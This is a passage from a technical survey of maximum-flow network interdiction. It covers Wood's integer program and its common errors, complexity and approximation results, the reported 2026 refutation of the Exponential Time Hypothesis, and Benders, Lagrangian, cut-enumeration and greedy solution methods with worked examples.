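Two conventions for the labels are in use, and both work. Royset and Wood give the source 0 and the sink 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues give the source the higher value and reverse the difference in the arc constraint. Combining the labels from one with the constraints from the other produces a program that counts arcs from the sink side to the source side. Network One has no such arcs, so the solver returns a remaining flow of 0 even before the interdictor removes any arcs. A run with a budget of zero catches this mistake, since it should reproduce the ordinary maximum flow. The test network needs some one-way arcs, because the wrong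 program gives the right answer if every link has the same capacity in both directions.

Leaving out βₖ ≥ 0 is harder to notice. In Network One, the zero-budget run still returns 12. With a budget of 1, the solver chooses the cut made up of the arcs into t, removes the arc of capacity 10 that is not in that cut, and sets that arc's β to −1. The objective is then 12 − 10 = 2, although 5 units can still reach t.

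A standard way to remove products of variables uses a large constant M, which here would give βₖ ≥ qₖ − Mxₖ. Wood's program needs only M = 1. With M = 2, the relaxation bound for Network Two with a budget of 1 falls from 6 to 0, because setting xₖ = ½ is then enough to cancel a whole arc. The integer program still finds the correct answer, a remaining flow of 8, but the solver starts with a useless bound.

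A very large M can make the answer wrong. Solvers accept values slightly off a whole number, often by as much as 0.00001. If M is 100,000, an xₖ of 0.00001 cancels an entire arc while using almost none of the budget. The solver then reports little or no flow, with a plan that removes nothing once the values are rounded. Croella and colleagues cite a counterexample from the wider literature on two-level problems in which tuning such constants by trial and error leads to solutions far from optimal.

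After solving the program, the modeller should check the reported value by rounding the xₖ, deleting the chosen arcs from the original network and computing the maximum flow again with separate code. In a correct program, the labels and the βₖ describe a real cut in the remaining network, so the reported value can never be lower than the recomputed maximum flow. If it is lower, the likely causes are a wrong sign, a missing arc, an overlarge constant or fractional removals. If it is higher, the solver may have stopped before finding the best cut for the chosen removals, or, in the penalised form, the penalty may be below 1.

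A match confirms what the plan achieves, but a better plan might still exist. On small networks, the modeller can check every plan; Network One with a budget of 1 has only six, including the one that removes nothing. The modeller can also test the program on Network Two, where a result of 6 for a budget of 1 probably means they forgot to require that the xₖ be whole numbers.

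## How hard the problem is and what guarantees exist

Wood's integer program is compact, but no known algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Wood showed in 1993 that the problem is strongly NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of others, including many routing and scheduling problems. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when every capacity and cost is a small whole number.

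### Why equal costs do not make the problem easy

Wood starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph H contains K vertices with an edge between every pair. According to Chestnut and Zenklusen (2018), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, his proof puts a new node in the middle of each edge of H and gives the two halves a direction. One choice of arcs that makes this work is:

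- from s to each edge's node, an arc of capacity 2 that costs 1 to remove;
- from each edge's node to the nodes for its two endpoints, arcs of capacity 1 that the interdictor cannot remove;
- from each vertex's node to t, an arc of capacity 1 that the interdictor cannot remove.

Each surviving edge can send one unit to each of its endpoints, and each vertex passes on at most one unit, so the remaining flow equals the number of vertices that the surviving edges touch. If the budget lets the interdictor remove all but K(K − 1)/2 of the edges, the surviving edges touch at least K vertices, and they touch exactly K only if those vertices form a clique. So the interdictor can reduce the flow to K exactly when H contains a clique of size K.

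For example, when K = 3, a graph with four vertices and four edges gives a budget of 1. If the graph is a triangle with a fourth vertex attached to one corner, removing the edge to that vertex leaves a flow of 3. If the graph is a square, removing any edge leaves three edges that still touch all four vertices, so the flow stays at 4.

The unremovable arcs are convenient but not necessary. We can give every arc a removal cost of 1 by multiplying all capacities by a number N larger than the budget, then replacing each unremovable arc with N parallel arcs of capacity 1. Spending the whole budget on these parallel arcs lowers the flow by less than N, which is too little to change the answer. N need not be much larger than the number of edges in H, so all the numbers stay small.

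When all arcs cost the same to remove, the knapsack problem inside each cut is trivial because the interdictor removes the largest arcs, so the difficulty must lie in choosing the cut. That choice is also easy if all capacities are equal. Aissi, Chen and Ravi (2019) point out in *Vertex Downgrading to Minimize Connectivity* that the interdictor can then find an ordinary minimum cut and spend the budget on its arcs, because the budget removes the same capacity from every cut.

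It is also hard to tell whether a budget can reduce the flow at all. Zenklusen (2018), in *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs*, shows this by adding an unremovable arc in front of the source. If that arc has capacity 8 in Network Two, the maximum flow is 8 and no single removal lowers it. If it has capacity 9, the maximum flow is 9 and one removal lowers it to 8. Anyone who could always answer the yes-or-no question could therefore find the lowest remaining flow by trying different capacities for the added arc.

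Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reduction in flow, because it would have to determine whether the interdictor can reduce the flow at all. Guarantees about the remaining flow avoid this obstacle, because finding the cut with the lowest total removal cost shows whether the interdictor can stop all flow.

### Networks without crossing arcs

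The problem is easier on planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat page without crossing arcs. Wollmer's 1964 method used this property to turn cuts into routes between the regions of the drawing. In *The Network Inhibition Problem* (1993), Cynthia Phillips extended the idea to arcs with different removal costs, and Zenklusen extended it to directed arcs.

In Zenklusen's version, each region of the drawing again becomes a node. Each original arc becomes a dual arc that crosses it from right to left, with length equal to the original arc's capacity and the same removal cost. A second dual arc runs the opposite way with length and removal cost 0, since arcs from the sink side to the source side add nothing to a cut. A minimal cut then corresponds to a closed loop that encloses s but not t.

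To recognise such loops, the algorithm fixes a path from s to t and counts how often a walk crosses it, with crossings in opposite directions cancelling. A loop that separates s from t in the right direction has a net count of 1. The algorithm looks for the closed walk with this count that is shortest after interdiction. A closed walk may pass through the same region more than once, but it always splits into simple loops, one of which has a net count of 1 and is no longer than the whole walk.

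The search must track how much of the budget each walk has used. In Cormican's drug example, a budget of $2 million requires only three totals if the police count in millions (0, 1 and 2), but more than two million if they count in dollars. An algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the numbers like this is called pseudo-polynomial. Having such an algorithm rules out strong NP-hardness for these networks (unless P = NP). The problem is still weakly NP-hard, meaning hard when the numbers are large, because interdicting even a network of two nodes and many parallel arcs, which is planar, is a knapsack problem.

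Phillips also gave a fully polynomial approximation scheme for planar networks. Such a scheme gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time that grows polynomially with the input size and the precision.

| Method | What the interdictor can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wollmer | Remove a given number of arcs | Source and sink on the outside of the drawing; equal removal costs |
| Phillips | Remove arcs with different costs, in whole or in part | Undirected arcs, one source, one sink, no node removal |
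| Zenklusen | Remove nodes and directed arcs | With several sources and sinks, answers only a narrower question |

The standard constructions for nodes and for several terminals don't help here, because they can destroy planarity. Splitting a node puts all its incoming arcs on one half and all its outgoing arcs on the other. If the two kinds alternate around the node, some arcs may have to cross after the split. Zenklusen gives a different transformation for node removal and node capacities that keeps the network planar.

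When a network has several sources and sinks and total supply equals total demand, his algorithm finds the smallest budget that makes it impossible to meet every sink's demand. He found no simple way to extend the algorithm to minimise the flow. It was unknown whether that harder problem is strongly NP-hard on planar networks, but he showed that solving it would also solve another problem of unknown difficulty, finding the k vertices of a planar graph with the most edges among them.

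His construction makes every vertex a source and puts a sink with a demand of 1 in the middle of every edge. A sink loses its supply only when the interdictor removes both endpoints of its edge, so the best k vertices to remove are the k with the most edges among them.

### A guarantee the user cannot choose

Most road and supply networks have some crossings, such as bridges over other roads, so planners also need methods for general networks. An α-approximation is a polynomial-time algorithm whose plan stays within the budget and leaves at most α times the smallest possible flow. *A Decomposition-Based Pseudoapproximation Algorithm for Network Flow Inhibition* (Burch, Carr and colleagues, 2003) presents a weaker result. The user picks a number ε > 0, and the algorithm returns a plan that meets one of two guarantees.

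The reasoning starts from the linear relaxation of Wood's program, whose corner solutions would all be whole numbers without the budget constraint. With that constraint, an optimal fractional solution is a mixture of at most two whole-number solutions. Let z be the relaxation bound and R the budget.

1. Solve the relaxation and split the result into a cheap plan, which costs at most R, and an expensive plan, which costs at least R. Let λ be the weight on the cheap plan.
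2. The average remaining flow is z, so the cheap plan leaves at most z/λ. The average cost is at most R, so the expensive plan costs at most R/(1 − λ).
3. If λ is at least ε/(1 + ε), return the cheap plan. It stays within the budget and leaves at most (1 + 1/ε) times the optimum.
4. Otherwise return the expensive plan. It costs less than (1 + ε) times the budget and leaves no more flow than the best plan within the budget.

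If the relaxation already gives a whole-number solution, that solution is optimal and no split is necessary.

In Network Two with a budget of 1, the plan within budget removes nothing (cost 0, flow 12), and the plan over budget removes both arcs of capacity 8 (cost 2, flow 0). Each plan has weight one half.

| ε | Smallest λ for the cheap plan | Plan returned | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1/3 | Remove nothing | Flow at most 3 times the optimum |
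| 1 | 1/2 | Remove nothing | Flow at most 2 times the optimum |
| 2 | 2/3 | Remove both arcs | Cost less than 3 times the budget |

The sensible plan, which removes one arc and leaves a flow of 8, never appears because its point on the cost-flow frontier lies above the straight line between the points for the other two plans.

The user chooses ε, but the network and the budget determine λ, and hence which guarantee applies. Suppose each arc in Network Two takes 10 aircraft to remove. With 18 aircraft, λ is 0.1. The expensive plan needs 20 aircraft, 11 percent too many, while the cheap plan still removes nothing and leaves a flow ten times the relaxation bound. This result helps only a commander who can borrow two more aircraft. With only 2 aircraft, λ is 0.9. Removing nothing then leaves a flow within 11 percent of the bound, but the expensive plan needs ten times the budget.

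Aissi and colleagues study node removal, where the same either-or guarantee holds. They also report that, if Uriel Feige's hypothesis about random logical formulas is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can always keep both the flow within just under 10 percent of the optimum and the cost within just under 4.2 percent of the budget.

### When the relaxation bound is far too low

The relaxation can be much weaker on a larger version of Network Two. Suppose 11 arcs of capacity 1,000 run from s to m, and 1,000 arcs of capacity 1 run from m to t. Every arc costs 1 to remove, and the budget is 10. The interdictor can't remove all the arcs out of s, and leaving even one still allows a flow of 1,000. The best plan is to remove ten of the small arcs, which leaves a flow of 990. The relaxation puts weight 1/11 on removing nothing and weight 10/11 on removing all 11 large arcs, which gives a bound of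 about 91. With more large arcs, and a budget always one short of removing them all, the ratio of the true optimum to the bound can grow without limit.

Solvers often improve such bounds with valid inequalities, which are extra constraints that every real plan satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. Altner, Ergun and Uhan devised two families of these for equal removal costs. In *The Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Problem*, they prove that no constant limits the gap even with all of them added. The inequalities may still help on particular networks, but comparing an algorithm's plans with the strengthened bound alone cannot prove that the algorithm has a constant ratio.

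Altner and his co-authors also show that approximating interdiction is at least as hard as approximating the R-interdiction covering problem. In that problem, an attacker closes R facilities so that the remaining ones cover as few customers as possible. The network in the clique proof has the same structure, since its flow equals the number of vertices that the surviving edges cover.

### The link to dense subgraphs

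A weak relaxation doesn't rule out a good approximation by other means. Chestnut and Zenklusen provide evidence about every polynomial-time algorithm by proving that an α-approximation for interdiction would give a 2α²-approximation for Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of choosing k vertices of a graph with as many edges among them as possible.

Their network resembles the one in the clique proof, but its links are undirected and the source connects to the vertices instead of the edges.

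| Link | Removal cost | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| s to each vertex | Unlimited | 1 |
| Each vertex to the middle of each of its edges | 1 | Unlimited |
| The middle of each edge to t | 1 | Unlimited |

Suppose the interdictor wants to block every vertex in a set C. This takes one unit of budget for each edge of the original graph with at least one endpoint in C. If both endpoints are in C, the interdictor can remove the link from the edge's middle to t, and if only one is, the interdictor can remove the half next to that endpoint. The total budget used is therefore the number of edges in the graph minus the number with both endpoints outside C. Each vertex outside C still sends one unit of flow, so the remaining flow equals the number of those vertices. Chestnut and Zenklusen show how to convert any other plan into one of this form without using more budget or increasing the remaining flow.

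With a budget equal to the number of edges minus ℓ, the interdictor therefore seeks the smallest set of vertices with at least ℓ edges among them. If the densest set of k vertices has ℓ edges, an α-approximation finds at most αk vertices with at least ℓ edges. Choosing k of these vertices at random keeps both ends of any given edge with probability roughly 1/α², and always at least 1/(2α²). A deterministic procedure can keep at least as many edges as the random choice does on average. Because ℓ is not known in advance, the algorithm tries every possible value.

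For instance, suppose the densest set of 100 vertices has 1,000 edges and α = 2. The interdiction plan may identify 200 vertices with 1,000 edges. Choosing 100 of these vertices at random keeps about 249 edges on average, more than the 125 that the theorem guarantees.

The network can have up to n² nodes, where n is the number of vertices in the Densest k-Subgraph instance, so the α in the theorem is the ratio for a network of that size. If Densest k-Subgraph has no approximation within a factor of n^ε, interdiction on a network with N nodes has none within N^(ε/4)/√2. Similar results hold for directed networks, for node removal, and for reaching a target flow at least cost.

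All of these statements are conditional. The theorem shows that an n^o(1)-approximation for interdiction, meaning one whose ratio grows more slowly than every fixed power of n, would give a similar one for Densest k-Subgraph. Nobody has found such an algorithm for Densest k-Subgraph, but the paper does not prove that none exists for interdiction. The best algorithm that Chestnut and Zenklusen cite for Densest k-Subgraph has a ratio of about n^(1/4). Even if nobody can improve on that, the formula gives a factor of only about 1.7 for an interdiction network with a million nodes.

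### An approximation that stays within the budget

Chestnut and Zenklusen also give the first approximation algorithm for interdiction that never exceeds the budget. It applies to undirected networks and has an approximation ratio of 2(n − 1), where n is the number of nodes. If every removal costs the same, the ratio is n − 1.

When every link costs the same to remove, the algorithm tries each link as the largest one that the best plan leaves in its cut. It treats links up to that size as small and the rest as large. The best plan removes all the large links in its cut and keeps all the small ones, so the algorithm looks for a cut with few enough large links to remove.

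This alone could pick a cut whose small links have far too much total capacity. Treat Network Two as undirected, with a budget of 1, and suppose that the largest link left is one of the two with capacity 8. Only the other link of capacity 8 is then large. A cut between m and t contains no large links, so it uses none of the budget and leaves a capacity of 12. The algorithm therefore also guesses a limit and merges any two nodes if the small links can carry more than the limit between them. If the limit is 8, m and t merge, because the small links between them carry 12. The only remaining cut separates s from the other nodes. The algorithm removes the large link in that cut and leaves a capacity of 8, which is optimal.

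When the guesses are right, the limit is no higher than the optimal remaining flow. Each pair of nodes on opposite sides of the chosen cut then has a small-link cut between them with capacity no higher than the optimum. A structure called a Gomory–Hu tree gives at most n − 1 such cuts that together include every small link in the chosen cut, so the ratio is n − 1. With unequal costs, the algorithm must also approximate the knapsack problem, which adds the factor of 2. Extra guesses can bring that factor arbitrarily close to 1, but they take more time.

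This guarantee is so weak that it is mainly of theoretical interest. In a network with 1,000 nodes, a plan could leave 1,998 times as much flow as the optimal plan and still meet it. Even in Network Two, the stronger guarantee for equal costs only limits the remaining flow to 16 units, more than the 12 that flow if the interdictor does nothing.

### What changed in October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses can be true. The hypothesis held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial factor times

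2^O(n log log n / √log n),

which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0.

Wood's NP-hardness proof and Chestnut and Zenklusen's reduction don't use the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so both still hold. The new algorithm also doesn't make interdiction problems faster to solve in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

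The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens the evidence that Densest k-Subgraph is hard to approximate. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) cites a proof that rules out almost-polynomial ratios, but only under that hypothesis. Proofs of this kind turn a formula into a much larger graph, so that a fast approximation on the graph would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. With the hypothesis refuted, they no longer rule out such an approximation. Results that assume the gap version of the hypothesis also lose their support, since the gap version implies the original.

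Fortnow stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. Some of the proofs may also survive under a weaker assumption, but someone would have to check each one separately. For example, if a proof needs only that 3-SAT takes more than about 2^√n steps, the new algorithm is much too slow to refute that assumption.

| Assumption | Ratios it rules out for Densest k-Subgraph | After October 2026 |
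|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Almost-polynomial ratios | False |
| NP has no subexponential randomised algorithms (Khot) | Ratios arbitrarily close to 1 | Unaffected |
| Random 3-SAT formulas are hard to refute (Feige) | Ratios arbitrarily close to 1 | Unaffected |
| Small Set Expansion Hypothesis | Every constant ratio | Unaffected, still unproved |

Khot's assumption still stands. Refuting it would take subexponential algorithms for all of NP, which would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and Fortnow says the new result does not come close to that. Feige's assumption also stands, because it concerns polynomial-time algorithms and the new algorithm is far slower. By Chestnut and Zenklusen's reduction, either assumption still implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate interdiction to within every ratio above 1.

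The Small Set Expansion Hypothesis implies more. *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026) defines it for graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges. Under the hypothesis, for every ζ > 0 there is a fraction δ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases. In the first, some set containing a fraction δ of the vertices has at most a share ζ of its edge ends on edges that leave the set. In the second, every set of that size has at least a share 1 − ζ on such edges.

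With ζ = 0.1, the densest set of that size keeps at least 90 percent of its edge ends inside in the first case and at most 10 percent in the second. An algorithm that approximated Densest k-Subgraph to within a factor of less than 9 could distinguish the two cases. Smaller values of ζ rule out every other constant factor. An α-approximation for interdiction with constant α would give a 2α²-approximation for Densest k-Subgraph, so the hypothesis rules that out as well, unless P = NP. *Approximation algorithm for maximum flow network interdiction problem* (Afsharirad, 2020) presents a heuristic as an α-approximation, but if the hypothesis is true and P ≠ NP, its α cannot be a constant that works for all networks.

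Fortnow's selection from the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proposed proof by OpenAI's model of the Unique Games Conjecture, a related claim about the difficulty of approximation. *Graph Partitioning with Demands* does not treat the conjecture as established, because the version of the proof written for computer checking leaves a step unproved. Even a complete proof would not settle the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, which implies the conjecture but is not known to follow from it. *Flows in High Degree Places* (November 2026) still had to assume the hypothesis to prove a hardness result for another network problem.

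Some evidence of hardness does not depend on any unproven assumption. Chestnut and Zenklusen cite proofs that large families of relaxations, much stronger than the linear one, leave gaps of n^ε for Densest k-Subgraph. *Supermodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (2025) cites newer lower bounds, from 2023, for the sum-of-squares family. These results rule out only the algorithms that rely on such relaxations.

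## Computing a plan and the trade-off between cost and flow

An ordinary integer-programming solver can often find a proven best plan in seconds for the road, rail or pipeline networks that planners usually work with, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

### When a standard solver is enough

Bentoumi and colleagues used the commercial solver CPLEX to solve the target version of Wood's integer program, which minimises cost subject to a limit on the remaining flow. They ran it on one thread of a laptop processor and limited each run to ten minutes. CPLEX found a proven optimum for all 93 problems on grids and on the roads of Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., each in about 11 seconds or less. It rarely had to branch because its automatic tightening of the linear relaxation usually produced the optimum.

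To find the limit of this approach, they generated random networks of increasing size.

| Nodes | Problems solved within ten minutes, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| 700 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 172 |
| 1,100 | 142 |
| 1,200 | 34 |
| 1,500 | 1 |

The node counts understate the limit for most planners, because these random networks contain between 20 and 80 percent of all possible arcs. Even the sparsest network with 1,000 nodes has about 200,000 arcs, while the road network has 3,670 nodes but fewer than 10,000 arcs.

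A planner who needs one plan for a network of that kind should therefore try a standard solver first. If the solver runs out of time, it still reports its best plan and a lower bound, and the difference shows how much better another plan could be. (On the unsolved random networks, though, the solver struggled to find good values for either.)

Other methods are attractive when the network is very large, when the planner wants the whole cost-flow frontier, or when no solver is available. Royset and Wood also considered the last case, arguing that analysts at a hastily organised military headquarters should not have to worry about software licences.

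### Benders decomposition: a plan, then a flow, then a constraint

Benders decomposition splits the problem into two smaller ones and solves them alternately. Solving the master problem gives a plan, and a maximum-flow computation finds the flow player's response to it. That response becomes a new constraint in the master problem.

For any flow of value v, the penalised form of the flow player's problem gives the lower limit v − Σₖ yₖxₖ, and each constraint is one of these limits. Cormican uses them as follows.

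1. Compute a maximum flow in the intact network and record its limit.
2. Solve the master problem, which looks for the plan within the budget that minimises z, where z must be at least as large as every recorded limit. The result is a lower bound on the remaining flow, because the master problem knows only some of the possible flows.
3. Compute the maximum flow that remains under this plan. The result is an upper bound, because the interdictor can actually achieve it.
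4. Stop if the best upper bound is close enough to the lower bound. Otherwise, record the new flow's limit and return to step 2.

This example uses Network Two with a budget of 1. Arcs a and b leave s, and arcs c, d and e enter t. The first flow sends 6 units on each of a and b and 4 on each of c, d and e.

| Round | Newest limit on z | Plan proposed | Lower bound | Flow the plan leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
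| 1 | 12 − 6xₐ − 6x_b − 4x_c − 4x_d − 4xₑ | Remove a | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 − 8x_b − 4x_c − 4x_d | Remove b | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 − 8xₐ − 4x_c − 4x_d | Any single arc | 8 | 8 |

In round 1, the master problem calculates that removing a leaves only 6 units of flow, because it does not yet include the flow player's reply of sending 8 units along b. By round 3 it includes both replies, no plan reduces the flow below 8 units, and the bounds meet.

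A different maximum flow, with 8 units on a and 4 on b, would have given a first lower bound of 4 instead of 6. Cormican's "flow-dispersion heuristic" avoids such lopsided flows. It looks for a maximum flow that keeps the amount on each arc small, by approximately minimising a quadratic function of the arc flows. The limits are then tighter, and the algorithm usually needs fewer rounds.

Cormican tested the basic method on square grids in which about half the arcs were open to attack.

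| Network | Budget | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes, 180 arcs | 3 | 5 | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 nodes, 180 arcs | 6 | 8 | 4.6 seconds |
| 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 3 | 8 | 24 seconds |
| 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 6 | 16 | 39 seconds |
| 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 9 | More than 40 | Stopped after 6 hours |

He ran these tests on a 60 MHz Pentium, so the absolute times mean little now, but the jump in the last row would be a concern on any computer. The maximum-flow computations stay easy as the budget grows, but the master problem gets harder because it has to choose among many more plans. With 870 arcs open to attack, there are about 100 million ways to remove three of them and nearly 10²¹ ways to remove nine.

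On a grid with 3,200 nodes, Benders decomposition took less than a third as long as a direct branch-and-bound search on the integer program. The flow-dispersion heuristic could cut the time to a fifth or less of what Benders alone took.

### Putting a price on the budget

Both approaches so far handle one budget at a time. Royset and Wood's algorithm computes the whole cost-flow frontier, mostly by solving ordinary minimum-cut problems.

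Lagrangian relaxation replaces the budget limit with a penalty of λ units of flow for each unit of budget the interdictor uses. For each arc k across a chosen cut, leaving the arc adds its capacity uₖ to the remaining flow, and removing it adds a penalty of λrₖ. The interdictor chooses the smaller of the two, so the minimum total of remaining flow and penalties, f(λ), is the capacity of a minimum cut in a network where arc k has capacity min(uₖ, λrₖ).

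The algorithm has three phases.

1. **Try a range of prices.** Start with λ equal to the smallest ratio uₖ/rₖ. Compute a minimum cut with the capacities min(uₖ, λrₖ), remove the arcs in it for which λrₖ ≤ uₖ, and record the plan's cost and remaining flow. Then raise λ and repeat until the price is so high that no removal is worthwhile.
2. **Aim at the gaps.** For each budget without a plan, take the nearest recorded points on either side and use the slope of the line between them as a new price.
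3. **Enumerate cuts.** For each budget that is still missing, search the cuts whose capacity at the chosen price is close to the minimum.

Every plan from the first phase is optimal for a budget equal to its own cost. Suppose a plan costs R′ and leaves a flow of F′, so that f(λ) = F′ + λR′. Since f(λ) is the lowest possible total of flow plus λ times cost, no plan that costs R′ or less can leave a flow below F′.

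On Network One, three ranges of λ give the whole frontier.

| Price λ | Cut out of s | Cut into t | Arcs removed | Cost | Remaining flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 2λ | 3λ, but at most 12 | Both arcs out of s | 2 | 0 |
| Between 5 and 7 | λ + 5 | 12 | The arc of capacity 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Above 7 | More than 12 | 12 | None | 0 | 12 |

The thresholds are the flow reductions along the frontier. The first removal reduces the flow by 7, so the interdictor makes it when the price is below 7. The second reduces the flow by a further 5, so it is worthwhile when the price is below 5.

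On Network Two, the same procedure finds only two points. When λ is below 6, the minimum cut is the one out of s, with a total of 2λ, and the interdictor removes both of its arcs. When λ is above 6, the minimum cut is the one into t, with a total of 12, and the interdictor removes nothing. The plan with cost 1 and flow 8 has a total of 8 + λ. This is at most 2λ only if λ is at least 8, and at most 12 only if λ is at most 4. No λ satisfies both conditions, so trying more values cannot find this plan.

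### Enumerating cuts to fill the gaps

Each price λ still gives a lower bound for the missing budget, because the flow remaining under any budget R is at least f(λ) − λR. In Network Two, the line between the two known points has slope 12/2 = 6. At a price of 6, the bound for a budget of 1 is 12 − 6 = 6, the same as the bound from the linear relaxation of Wood's program.

A similar bound holds for each cut separately. Subtracting λR from the cut's capacity at price λ gives a lower bound on the capacity left in that cut, however the interdictor spends the budget on it. If this bound is at least as high as the flow left by the best plan found so far, the algorithm can skip the cut. Otherwise, it solves the knapsack problem for that cut.

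For a budget of 1 in Network Two, the best known plan at first is to remove nothing, which leaves a flow of 12. Both cuts have a bound of 6, which is below 12, so the algorithm has to examine both. Solving the knapsack problem for each cut gives a remaining flow of 8. There are no other cuts to check, so the missing point is (1, 8).

In a large network, the algorithm arranges the cuts in a search tree in which each cut has at least the priced capacity of the cut above it. Once the bound for one cut is too high, the algorithm can discard all the cuts below it. It also stops searching when the best plan is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum (1 or 5 percent in the tests), so points from this phase may be slightly worse than optimal. In the worst case, the number of cuts to examine still grows exponentially.

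Royset and Wood compared this algorithm with a hybrid that differed only in the third phase, where it called CPLEX instead of enumerating cuts. Both ran on a 3 GHz laptop. The times below are for whole frontiers at a tolerance of 1 percent.

| Test networks | Enumerating cuts | Calling CPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 40 by 80 nodes, every removal costs 1 | 6 seconds | 318 seconds |
| The same grid, two versions with mixed costs | 23 and 28 seconds | 1,620 and 2,257 seconds |
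| Roads, northern border to southern border | 0.2 to 1.2 seconds | 7 to 23 seconds |
| Roads, centre to outskirts | 0.5 to 8.5 seconds | 8 to 20 seconds |

Enumerating cuts was 40 times faster on average. The advantage was smallest in a few of the centre-to-outskirts problems, where CPLEX had much better bounds and needed almost no search. In one of these, enumeration visited an average of 959 cuts per budget and took 8.5 seconds, while the hybrid took 14.2. With the tolerance relaxed to 5 percent, enumeration took 0.7 seconds.

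Solvers have improved greatly since 2007. On grids of the same size, Bentoumi and colleagues' runs averaged 2.2 seconds for a single target. At that rate, a 50-point frontier would take about two minutes, which most planners could accept. Royset and Wood's algorithm is probably still faster for whole frontiers, since it needed less than half a minute on much older hardware. But Bentoumi and colleagues did not rerun it, so how much faster it would be today is unclear.

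### Why choosing one arc at a time can fail

A planner without a solver or special code might try a greedy method, which removes the arc that reduces the flow most, recomputes the flow and repeats. This works on Network One, where it removes the arc of capacity 10 and then the arc of capacity 5, reducing the flow from 12 to 5 and then to 0.

On Network Two, removing any one of the five arcs leaves a flow of 8, so the first choice is a tie. If the planner removes an arc of capacity 4, the best second choice is another arc of capacity 4, which leaves a flow of 4. Removing both arcs of capacity 8 would have left no flow.

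A better rule for breaking ties would not fix the problem. If the two arcs out of s have capacity 9 instead of 8, removing one of them leaves a flow of 9 and removing an arc into t leaves 8, so the greedy method strictly prefers the arc into t. It still ends with a flow of 4, although the optimum is 0. In this network, the best plans for budgets of 1 and 2 have no arc in common, so a commander who carries out the first plan and later receives more aircraft may regret the first attack.

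Greedy selection goes wrong here because removing an arc can reduce the flow only a little by itself but a lot once another arc has been removed. Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026), in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*, determine when this happens. The remaining flow is submodular if, whatever the interdictor has already removed, removing two disjoint sets of arcs together always reduces it by at least the sum of the separate reductions. The gain from removing an arc then grows as the attack proceeds. The remaining flow is supermodular if the inequality is always reversed, in which case the gain shrinks.

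Their test depends only on where the attackable arcs are. Ignoring arc direction, it covers every route through the network that does not pass through a source or sink along the way.

- If any two attackable arcs on such a route always point the same way along it, gains shrink for every choice of capacities.
- If they always point in opposite directions, gains grow for every choice of capacities.
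- If neither pattern holds throughout, some capacities will break each rule.

The example networks contain both patterns. An arc out of s and an arc into t lie one after the other and point the same way, so they are substitutes. In Network One, removing an arc into t reduces the flow by 4 if it is removed first, but by nothing if the arc of capacity 10 has already been removed. The two arcs out of s are complements because they lie side by side, and a route that uses both must follow one forwards and the other backwards. Removing the arc of capacity 5 reduces the flow by 2 if it is removed first, but by 5 if the arc of capacity 10 has already been removed.

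Gains can grow in this sense without creating a gap that Royset and Wood's prices miss. Network One's two best targets are complements, yet the steps of its frontier shrink from 7 to 5. This is possible because the frontier compares the best plans at different budgets, while submodularity compares the effect of removing the same arc at different stages of an attack.

In an intermediate case, every attackable arc belongs to the original minimum cut. Each removal then lowers that cut's capacity by the arc's full capacity and lowers no other cut's by more, so the cut stays minimal and the reductions in flow add up. In either example network, removing the three arcs into t one at a time reduces the maximum flow from 12 to 8, then 4, then 0.

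A planner can trust the greedy method when these conditions hold. If gains shrink and every removal costs the same, a theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction in flow. No such fraction can be guaranteed for networks in general unless P = NP. The conditions are restrictive, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, but a planner can check them by solving a number of linear programs that grows only with the square of the number of attackable arcs.

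They use the conditions to generate strong constraints for exact algorithms. They tested this on a harder problem in which the flow player can pay to repair arcs after the attack. Repairs are yes-or-no decisions, so the duality step behind Wood's program no longer works. The test networks had between 100 and 10,000 arcs, and the interdictor could attack five arcs, removing 80 percent of each one's capacity. The new method found the optimum every time, in less than 250 seconds even on the largest networks. MibS, a general solver for two-level problems, reached its one-hour limit on networks with 5,000 arcs.

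This test was favourable, however, because there were at most 100 attackable arcs and they all came from a single cut, which guarantees that gains grow. For networks that mix the two patterns, Zhou and colleagues show how to derive valid constraints from parts of the network, but leave the best way to choose those parts to future work.

### Reaching a target flow at least cost

Bentoumi and colleagues developed the first exact methods designed for the target goal, a remaining flow of at most T. They compare four integer programs. The first three use only the removal decisions xₖ as variables and represent the flow player with one constraint for each flow of value greater than T.

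- **Benders constraints.** For every such flow, with value v, the plan must satisfy v − Σₖ yₖxₖ ≤ T.
- **Target-flow constraints.** For every such flow, the plan must remove at least one arc that the flow uses.
- **Both families together.**
- **The compact program.** This is the target version of Wood's program.

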